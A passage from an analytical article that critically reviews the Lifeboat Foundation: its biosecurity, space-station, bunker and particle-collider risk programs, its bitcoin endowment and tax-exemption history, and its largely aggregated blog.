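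The forecast that robotics could become dangerous "as early as 2035" is harder to check. It gives only an earliest date and doesn't define "dangerous", so it would not be disproved if nothing happened in 2035. If it is wrong, the danger will probably have come sooner. The foundation expected trouble from nanotechnology about fifteen years before robots and AI, but AI has advanced quickly while molecular manufacturing has remained a proposal. Its early priorities followed the same mistaken order, as it had a NanoShield report in 2006, when its AI program was still in preparation.

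### BioShield

The foundation considers biological weapons and new diseases probably the most immediate danger to life on Earth, and its most practical proposals address them. In *BioShield*, Maurer argues that every company that makes custom DNA should check its orders for dangerous sequences. Many already did, but their lists flagged whole organisms and produced false alarms that staff had to examine by hand, which is unworkable for a supplier with a thousand orders a day. Maurer recommends better software and lists of specific dangerous sequences.

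He also wants a confidential hotline for scientists who aren't sure whether an experiment is safe. His example is a government grant to measure how toxic botox is. The method required stabilizing the ultrapure toxin, which the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to do in the 1960s. A biologist couldn't be expected to know that this was a missing step in making a weapon. Codes of conduct would not help much in such a case, but advice from someone who knew the history would be useful.

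Other proposals deal with an outbreak already under way. Governments would stockpile two reusable respirators for every citizen, along with antiviral drugs and ventilators, and aircraft would have ultraviolet lamps in their ventilation systems. In a milder pandemic, officials might give cash prizes to randomly chosen people wearing respirators. Maurer argues that respirators cost far less than lockdowns, and cites Taiwan in 2020 as a place that kept nearly all its businesses open. Taiwan also had strict border controls and quarantine, so respirators alone don't explain why businesses could stay open.

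In its FAQ, the foundation asks for $100 billion to speed up defenses against viruses but gives no timetable or breakdown. That is about 17 times what the US government spent on biosecurity in 2012, which the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) put at nearly $6 billion. Maurer would spend at least some of the money on prizes for reaching set goals, paying only for results.

The foundation's call to keep dangerous genomes unpublished is hard to reconcile with the rest of the program. Maurer wants software that designs treatments from a virus's genome, and companies can't screen for sequences they don't have. The ban that Kurzweil proposed would have covered only the US government's public websites, so copies elsewhere would have remained available. *BioShield* itself directs readers to the 1918 influenza recipe. Giving vetted researchers access to a restricted database would be a reasonable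 compromise, but the foundation doesn't propose this.

### Ark I and the bunkers

If the shields fail, the foundation wants some people to be living in space. *Ark I*, by Dickey, Doehring and Globus, describes a space station with four wheels, each 150 meters in radius and home to 250 people. The wheels would turn about 2.44 times a minute to imitate gravity, and that speed at that radius does give almost exactly the pull at the Earth's surface. Michael Dickey, who did most of the design and all the artwork, was working full time for a pharmaceutical company, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Dickey*.

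The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ark I Design/Construction* is most detailed about the living quarters. It specifies rooms 7.5 meters square that crews could seal in an emergency, beams in ten-meter segments, and a choice of wall panels with doors or windows, but gives no total weight, cost or building schedule. Dickey and colleagues suggest blocking radiation with either powerful magnetic fields or ten tons of shielding per square meter of hull. With shielding, a strip only one room wide around the rim of one wheel would need about 70,000 tons, more than 150 times the mass of the International Space Station. The team would bring bulk material from the Moon and asteroids, which would first require mines there.

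Independence from Earth would be harder still. Doehring writes in *Space Habitats* that a habitat becomes truly self-sufficient only when people can make its most complicated parts in space. He singles out nuclear reactors as especially difficult, and Ark I would have four. Dickey and colleagues list quick resupply from Earth among the advantages of putting Ark I in orbit, 400 kilometers up, rather than on the Moon or Mars. Resupply makes sense during construction, but a station that still depends on Earth cannot yet serve as a refuge from a disaster there.

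The foundation objects to deep-sea colonies because of the danger from grey goo and the water pressure. A spacecraft has to hold in one atmosphere of pressure, while a deep-sea colony has to keep out hundreds. That gives space an engineering advantage, but a sea colony needs no rockets and the water would shield it from radiation. The foundation also favors space for social reasons. Dickey and colleagues call a space settlement "the ultimate gated community", where controlling immigration is easy and people can live in fairly homogeneous groups.

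This preference for small groups underlies the claim that Earth needs six million times as much security as a colony. Suppose each person has the same small chance, p, of destroying the place where they live. A place with N people then survives with probability (1 − p)^N, so a larger population needs a proportionally smaller p to be equally safe.

But p would not be the same, because destroying all human life on Earth would take an extraordinary weapon, while a fire, a bomb or a fault in the air supply might kill everyone on a space station. The foundation notes that Israel can protect an aircraft more easily than a whole country, but airlines search passengers so carefully because one small bomb can kill everybody on board. Colonies are an advantage when there are many of them, far enough apart that they don't fail together. Ark I alone would add only one fragile place to live.

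Bunkers are a cheaper way to add places. Van Nedervelde, Wang and Wells present the LifeShield Bunkers program as a fallback and invite readers to sign up, promising to contact them if enough people in one area are interested. They suggest that a large bunker could resemble Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat whose failure Scott Aaronson cited against the ark, but they offer no design. Most of their advice is about using stronger nails, windows and cement in ordinary buildings, where people already spend most of their time. This is sensible advice for hurricanes and earthquakes, but they give no calculation for the 10- to 50-fold reduction in deaths they promise.

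### The Large Hadron Collider

One danger on the foundation's list came from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European physics laboratory CERN built near Geneva to smash protons together at very high energy. Before it started up in 2008, opponents filed a lawsuit in the United States asking for a new safety assessment. The Uehiro Centre's *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics* explained that opponents feared the collider might produce tiny black holes or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that turn ordinary matter into more strangelets. Some also feared a collapse of the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

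The Lifeboat Foundation took these fears seriously without claiming that disaster was likely. Its *ParticleAcceleratorShield* page mentions papers that question physicists' expectation that small black holes evaporate, but also acknowledges that neither Martin Rees nor Nick Bostrom is greatly concerned. Its main argument is that nobody would call the LHC's work "experiments" if the outcome were already known. This argument is weak, because scientists can be unsure what an experiment will find and still be sure that it won't destroy the planet. The foundation asks for readers' thoughts on the page but doesn't call for closing the LHC, and by January 2026 the program was no longer among the twelve programs listed on the home page. The FAQ proposes colonies away from Earth as the remedy for such accidents, but they would not help against a collapsing vacuum.

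The alarm came from guests on the foundation's blog, especially Otto Rössler, a chaos researcher at the University of Tübingen. Rössler (2011), in *Summary of My Scientific Results on the LHC-Induced Danger to the Planet*, claimed that black holes never evaporate and carry no electric charge, so CERN's detectors would miss them. Most would fly through the Earth, he wrote, but any slower than 11 kilometers a second would stay inside, and one of these would grow exponentially and shrink the planet to 2 centimeters in a few years. He put the chance that the LHC would make black holes at about 10 percent.

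CERN's main answer is that cosmic rays, particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. A cosmic ray strikes a proton that is almost at rest, so only part of its energy is available for the collision. That part is roughly the square root of 2 × E × mc², where E is the energy of the ray and mc² is the energy in a proton's mass. To match the LHC's design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts, a ray needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Physicists have recorded rays with more than a thousand times as much. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, concluded from the survival of the Earth and other astronomical bodies that such collisions are harmless.

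Rössler saw a gap in the simplest version of this argument. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while protons that collide head-on in the LHC could create something slow enough to stay. CERN therefore also relies on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes and still exist despite being hit by cosmic rays. Theory suggests that strangelets would decay within a billionth of a second, and no sign of them had appeared at an earlier American collider, where they were more likely to form.

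Rössler replied that a black hole would stop growing once it sank into the frictionless core of a neutron star. In a 2012 post, he also tried to answer the white-dwarf argument. He wrote that black holes might be so small that they rarely hit anything, even in a white dwarf. In that case, very old white dwarfs should not exist. Astronomers could look for them, and finding any would show that the LHC was safe. If the universe is only about 14 billion years old, as most astronomers think, no white dwarf is old enough for the test, and failing to find one would not show whether the LHC was safe. But Rössler wrote that if the universe were much older, as another theory holds, the absence of very old white dwarfs would make it highly probable that the LHC was already producing black holes that could consume the Earth.

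Other contributors disagreed with him on the same blog. Tom Kerwick had cited white dwarfs as evidence that the LHC was safe, although Kerwick (2014) later added in *Affirmation / ES Technical Note on LHC Collider Safety (p-p/MBH)* that white dwarfs might not stop the heaviest black holes in theories with eight or more dimensions. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had covered that case in 2008, finding that a black hole in those theories would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. Steve Nerlich, a member of the foundation's Space Settlement Board, used *Eminent physicists who dismiss LHC conspiracy theories* (Nerlich, 2011) to collect statements from leading physicists and counter the "codswallop" on the blog.

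A guest post at the Lifeboat Foundation mentioned a better reason for caution, which comes from a study of low-probability, high-stakes risks by board member Rafaela Hillerbrand and others. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the chance that they made a mistake may be much larger, and then that possibility matters more than the calculated probability. This problem affects any argument that depends on a single theory. The cosmic-ray argument is less vulnerable because it works even if black holes don't evaporate and uses several kinds of stars.

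Rössler also claimed that a court in Cologne had asked for a safety conference. Readers of the Lifeboat Foundation's *Rossler-Cook versus Hawking and the CERN Detectors* looked up the documents. The judges had recorded an opinion that such a conference "should be possible", but they rejected the lawsuit and held that a court could not order one.

In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Black holes are different* (2011), he warned that the Earth might shrink to 2 centimeters in perhaps five years. In July 2012 he estimated the risk that the LHC had already doomed the planet at about 4 percent. The five years ended in 2016, and the Earth had not shrunk. The foundation's blog continued to cover the subject, and in January 2019 it carried a post against CERN's plan for a larger collider, a 100-kilometer ring priced at about 24 billion euros.

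## Where did its money come from, and what has it produced?

Eric Klien is president of the Lifeboat Foundation and chairman of its board of directors, so he leads the board that oversees his work. In 2020 the other directors were Carl Martinez, Philippe Van Nedervelde, Chris Haley and Sergio Tarrero. The five directors were legally responsible for the foundation's money, unlike the 3,000 people on its advisory boards.

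When the press visited, the Lifeboat Foundation's headquarters was Klien's home. By January 2026 the foundation was looking for a headquarters supervisor, whom Klien would train near Austin, Texas. The duties included "financial paperwork" and cleaning, and the two qualities it asked for were "follow through" and a strong interest in safeguarding humanity. The foundation had lost its tax exemption in 2020 because of missing tax filings.

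### Gifts before bitcoin

Cohen reported in 2010, when the foundation's tax returns were available online, that it had received only about $140,000 in gifts, grants and contributions from 2004 through 2008. That averages about $28,000 a year, less than the $30,000 cost of the study of diamond replicators that Robert Freitas proposed.

The foundation had raised over $500,000 by December 2011, according to Ashlee Vance's article in *Bloomberg Businessweek*. The money came from individuals and from companies that match their employees' gifts, and most of it went to "supporting conferences and publishing papers". If this total and Cohen's include the same things, at least $360,000 arrived outside the years Cohen covered. Even if nearly all of that came between 2009 and 2011, it would average about $120,000 a year, roughly a tenth of what MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute had a few years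 later.

### The bitcoin endowment fund

In 2013 the foundation turned to bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send to one another without a bank. The banking crisis in Cyprus that March prompted the move, after large depositors lost about half their money under the terms of an international rescue. In its *Bitcoin Endowment Fund*, the foundation also argued that bitcoin could reach people in the more than 60 countries that PayPal blocked, and that government-backed money loses its value, pointing out that the dollar had lost over 97 percent since its first issue.

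That loss took generations, so it hardly affects a charity that spends its gifts within a year or two. Bitcoin was much riskier over a short period. The foundation called bitcoin's fluctuations "a minor problem" in November 2013, and by January 2015 the price had fallen by more than 70 percent. But anyone who kept holding eventually made an enormous profit.

An endowment usually invests its capital and spends the returns. Bitcoin pays no interest, so the foundation had to sell coins to spend from its fund. It hoped to start a trend of nonprofits holding bitcoins "instead of just spending them all", and invited the public to suggest uses for its holdings. Its one stated plan was to support cryptography to protect against an all-powerful surveillance state.

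*Fast Company* reported $72,000 in bitcoin donations and pledges in April 2013. The largest known contribution came from Brian Cartmell, an internet entrepreneur on the foundation's advisory boards, who pledged 500 bitcoins and offered to match the next 500 that others gave. The foundation announced his pledge in September in *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013). Two months later, it put the fund at $500,000 and again credited his pledge in *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013).

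The rise probably came entirely from bitcoin's price, not from new gifts. A bitcoin cost about $125 in late September and more than $700 in late November, enough of an increase to turn $100,000 into more than $500,000. Cartmell's offer to match the next 500 bitcoins was still open in November, in the same words. Meanwhile, the number of bitcoin-related board members the foundation named grew from 23 in September to 26 in November. The September list included Vitalik Buterin, who later cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

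### How much did it receive, and what is left?

In *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*, the cryptocurrency news site Protos counted over 1,100 bitcoins and 190 ether, the currency of Ethereum, at addresses where the foundation had kept its coins. An address works somewhat like an account number, and anyone can look up what has gone in and out of it. The foundation's donors included Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Charlie Lee, who created the currency Litecoin and gave ten litecoins.

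Other donors apparently did not take up Cartmell's offer in full, because the bitcoin total is below the 1,500 it would have produced: his pledge of 500, 500 from other donors and 500 more from him.

Nobody can reliably convert Protos's total into dollars, because the foundation's proceeds depend on when it sold. A holding of 1,100 bitcoins was worth $110,000 at $100 each, a typical price in the spring of 2013, and $110 million at $100,000 each, a price bitcoin passed in late 2024. The public record of transactions shows coins going to an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrencies, but not whether the owner then sold them or at what price.

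The total may also count some coins more than once. Protos found that coins in several of the addresses often ended up in others belonging to the foundation. If a donor sent 500 bitcoins to one address and the foundation moved them to another, the total would count 1,000. Protos did not publish a total without these transfers.

It is similarly unclear whether the ether was a new donation. Nearly all of it, about 190 ether, came from an address labeled with the name of the exchange Bitfinex. A donor may have sent it from an account there, but the foundation also used Bitfinex and could have bought the ether with bitcoins it already had.

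Protos has published conflicting accounts of what remains. Its earlier article, *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go*, dates from around the start of February in 2022 or a later year. Protos found "nearly nothing" in the wallets the foundation listed at the time, and wrote that no one knew what had happened to millions of dollars in bitcoin. In the later article with the 1,100-bitcoin count, Protos said the foundation had "significant holdings" but gave no amount.

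Both could be right. The later article used addresses that the foundation had listed previously, and the coins may have moved to other wallets, so an empty wallet is weak evidence that somebody spent them. An unspecified "significant" amount is equally weak evidence that a large fund survives. The foundation's page about the fund gives neither a balance nor a record of spending. The foundation could settle the question by publishing its current addresses and a list of sales.

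If the Lifeboat Foundation had kept only Cartmell's 500 bitcoins until 2021, when the price passed $60,000, they would have been worth more than $30 million, making it one of the richer organizations in its field. Its known projects since 2013 are far smaller, so it either sold most of its coins early and cheaply or kept them and spent very little.

The newer donors are mostly businesses. Protos found divorce lawyers, personal injury attorneys, casinos and cannabis dispensaries on the donor list, and presumed they were paying for links. Search engines tend to rank a page higher when established websites link to it, so a link from a site as old and large as Lifeboat's has some commercial value. Payments for links don't indicate much support for the foundation's mission.

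The donor list is also not entirely reliable. It listed the software developer J. R. Willett as having given less than $5, but he told Protos that he had been a member and never a donor.

### Did it lose its tax exemption?

The Lifeboat Foundation lost its tax exemption, though it has apparently regained it. The US Internal Revenue Service automatically revokes a charity's exemption if the charity fails to file a required return or notice for three consecutive years. The foundation last filed in 2016 and had been on the revocation list since 2020, according to Protos. In the meantime, its donation page still described gifts as tax-deductible "to the fullest extent of the law". The law allows no deduction for gifts to a charity without an exemption, so the phrase was misleading even if literally defensible.

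A charity on the list may have since regained its exemption. The IRS keeps organizations there after reinstating them and adds the reinstatement date, according to the IRS's *Automatic exemption revocation for nonfiling*. The IRS suggests checking for reinstatement by looking in its master file of exempt organizations for a ruling date later than the revocation.

The charity directory Gudsy lists the foundation's taxpayer number, 80-0034805, with 501(c)(3) status, deductible donations and a ruling date of August 2024. A ruling four years after the revocation is consistent with a reinstatement and hard to explain otherwise, but a commercial directory can contain mistakes, and the IRS's own entry would be better proof.

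In a later article, Protos treated the revocation list as proof that the foundation couldn't keep its nonprofit status. The foundation had not answered Protos's request for verification when the article was published. The list alone cannot show that the foundation lacked nonprofit status on any date after August 2024.

People who gave to the foundation between its listing in 2020 and its new application could not deduct their gifts unless its reinstatement was backdated to the revocation. According to the IRS's *Automatic revocation of exemption*, donors can deduct gifts made before a charity's name appears on the list, but not gifts made while the revocation is in force. Reinstatement usually takes effect from the day the charity applied, although the IRS's *Reinstatement of tax-exempt status after automatic revocation* allows it to be backdated to the revocation in limited circumstances.

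Cohen could report the foundation's income in 2010 because it was still filing returns. The filings stopped just before bitcoin's price rose from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to nearly $20,000 that December, so the usual public accounts are missing for the years in which the fund could have become valuable. A reinstated charity must file every year again, but if its annual receipts are normally $50,000 or less, it may send a short electronic notice that doesn't give the value of its assets. New filings therefore might not show what the foundation holds.

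The taxpayer number also helps distinguish this foundation's accounts from those of organizations with similar names. Cause IQ lists a different Lifeboat Foundation in Chicago, a private grantmaking foundation that has since closed. Lucido Data's *LIFEBOAT Foundation USA* describes a Las Vegas charity that had $1.8 million in assets in 2024 and gives emergency relief to employees of the casino company Caesars.

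### Books, prizes and grants

The foundation's best-known publication is *Visions of the Future* (2015), an anthology of science fiction and essays on subjects including AI, androids, faster-than-light travel and longer human lives. The philosopher Stephen Cave reviewed it in the *Financial Times* in January 2016, in an article about whether predicting the future is futile or necessary. A review in a major newspaper is a real achievement for a small nonprofit, and the foundation's contacts among established writers must have helped.

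Harry Bentham, a member of the foundation's futurists' board and so not an independent reviewer, reviewed the anthology for the transhumanist magazine *H+* that March.

In 2013 the foundation presented the $1,000 "Lifeboat to the Stars" award at the Campbell Conference, an annual science fiction meeting in Kansas. The award honored the best science fiction of any length from the previous two years that helped readers understand the benefits, means and difficulties of travel between stars. The topic fits Klien's original wish to get people off the Earth.

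The foundation also paid for high-altitude experiments by Teachers in Space, a program that brings space science into schools. In April 2018 it announced that it was funding the flight of small 3D-printed satellites, built for classrooms, on Perlan II, an engineless glider designed to reach the edge of space. This is one of the few cases in which its money clearly paid for hardware that was meant to fly, though the project was educational and did little to protect anyone from a catastrophe.

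The bitcoin fund also led to a working product, a Windows version of oclvanitygen, which is a free program that searches for bitcoin addresses beginning with a chosen word. Hobbyists may have found it useful, but it has no connection with human survival. The program generates random addresses until one matches. Addresses use 58 characters, so each additional letter makes the search about 58 times as long, and speed matters. The Lifeboat Foundation said its version ran nearly four times as fast as the old one on powerful AMD graphics cards. It used such a search to get donation addresses that start with "1Lifeboat" and "1Endowment".

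### The Lifeboat News blog

By number of items, the foundation's largest product is its blog, Lifeboat News. In the summer of 2009 the blog was small, and members contributed to it. One archive page (Lifeboat Foundation, 2009) holds ten posts dated June 18 to July 17, or one every three days. Four are original pieces, two are notices of a conference and a series of courses, and four relay news reports. Contributors ended some of the news items with a short plug such as "Got Lifeboat?"

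The original posts were uneven but serious. Ruth Itzhaki, who studied whether the virus behind cold sores contributes to Alzheimer's disease, asked if any member knew of a sponsor and complained that funding panels praised the research but then gave their money to safer projects. Another contributor described a NASA method for building metal parts layer by layer from molten wire, which a space colony could use to make its own spares without heavy machinery or molds.

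One contributor argued in a post against putting much money into asteroid defense, one of the foundation's own causes. A body 10 kilometers wide hits the Earth about once every 30 million years. The contributor considered the 20 years from 2030 to 2050, after which nanotechnology was supposed to make other defenses obsolete. Even if impacts were temporarily 100 times as frequent, the chance of such a collision in those 20 years would be 1 in 15,000. A system for deflecting asteroids could also serve as a weapon, and the contributor put that danger at a similar level.

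The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on nanotechnology arriving on schedule. If nanotechnology is late, the period without protection is longer than 20 years. The contributor did not want to abandon asteroid defense altogether, and recommended first studying recent craters and dark comets to estimate the risk. The blog did at least publish a post that questioned the foundation's programs.

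Board members continued to write for the foundation. Reno Tibke, who ran the website Anthrobotic, introduced himself to its readers as a new member and recommended an article on another site about leaving the Earth before it dies. An essay on the foundation's motto, *Safeguarding Humanity*, argued that governments, universities, hospitals and churches had each taken on part of that task, but that before Lifeboat only comic-book heroes had claimed all of it. The essay would be hard to find now because it has appeared as far back as page 1,455 of the futurism category.

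The archive's page numbers show roughly how fast the blog has grown. One post from July 2009 was on page 12,229 in January 2025 and on page 13,357 that June. At ten posts a page, that shift of 1,128 pages means about 11,280 new posts in roughly five months, or 75 a day. The true figure could be from about 60 to 95, depending on the exact dates in January and June. From July 2009 to January 2025, the average was about 22 a day.

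Seventy-five posts a day is more than 2,000 a month. Even if board members wrote ten original essays a month, those would be less than half a percent of the total. The rest must be mostly links to other sites' news or summaries of it. This can be convenient for readers who want science news in one place, and it keeps the site large and active, which probably also makes it more attractive to businesses paying for links. But the number of posts doesn't measure how much the foundation has learned about existential risk, and the occasional original essay is soon hard to find among the news posts.

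### What journalists made of it

In 2010, Vance quoted Sonia Arrison, a supporter of the foundation, as saying it was "basically a Website" that "raises money for various things." She presumably didn't mean this as an attack, and it was a fair description at the time. The foundation had been running on $28,000 a year, which was far too little to build an asteroid defense.

Vance wrote in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in December 2011 that it was "unclear how far along any of these projects is". This was more damaging, since a small budget excuses slow progress but not a failure to report it. Richard Loosemore had called the foundation ineffectual the same year, and Protos reported years later that it had shared no proof of progress on its shields or space habitats. By then the foundation had received hundreds of bitcoins, so lack of money was a weaker excuse.
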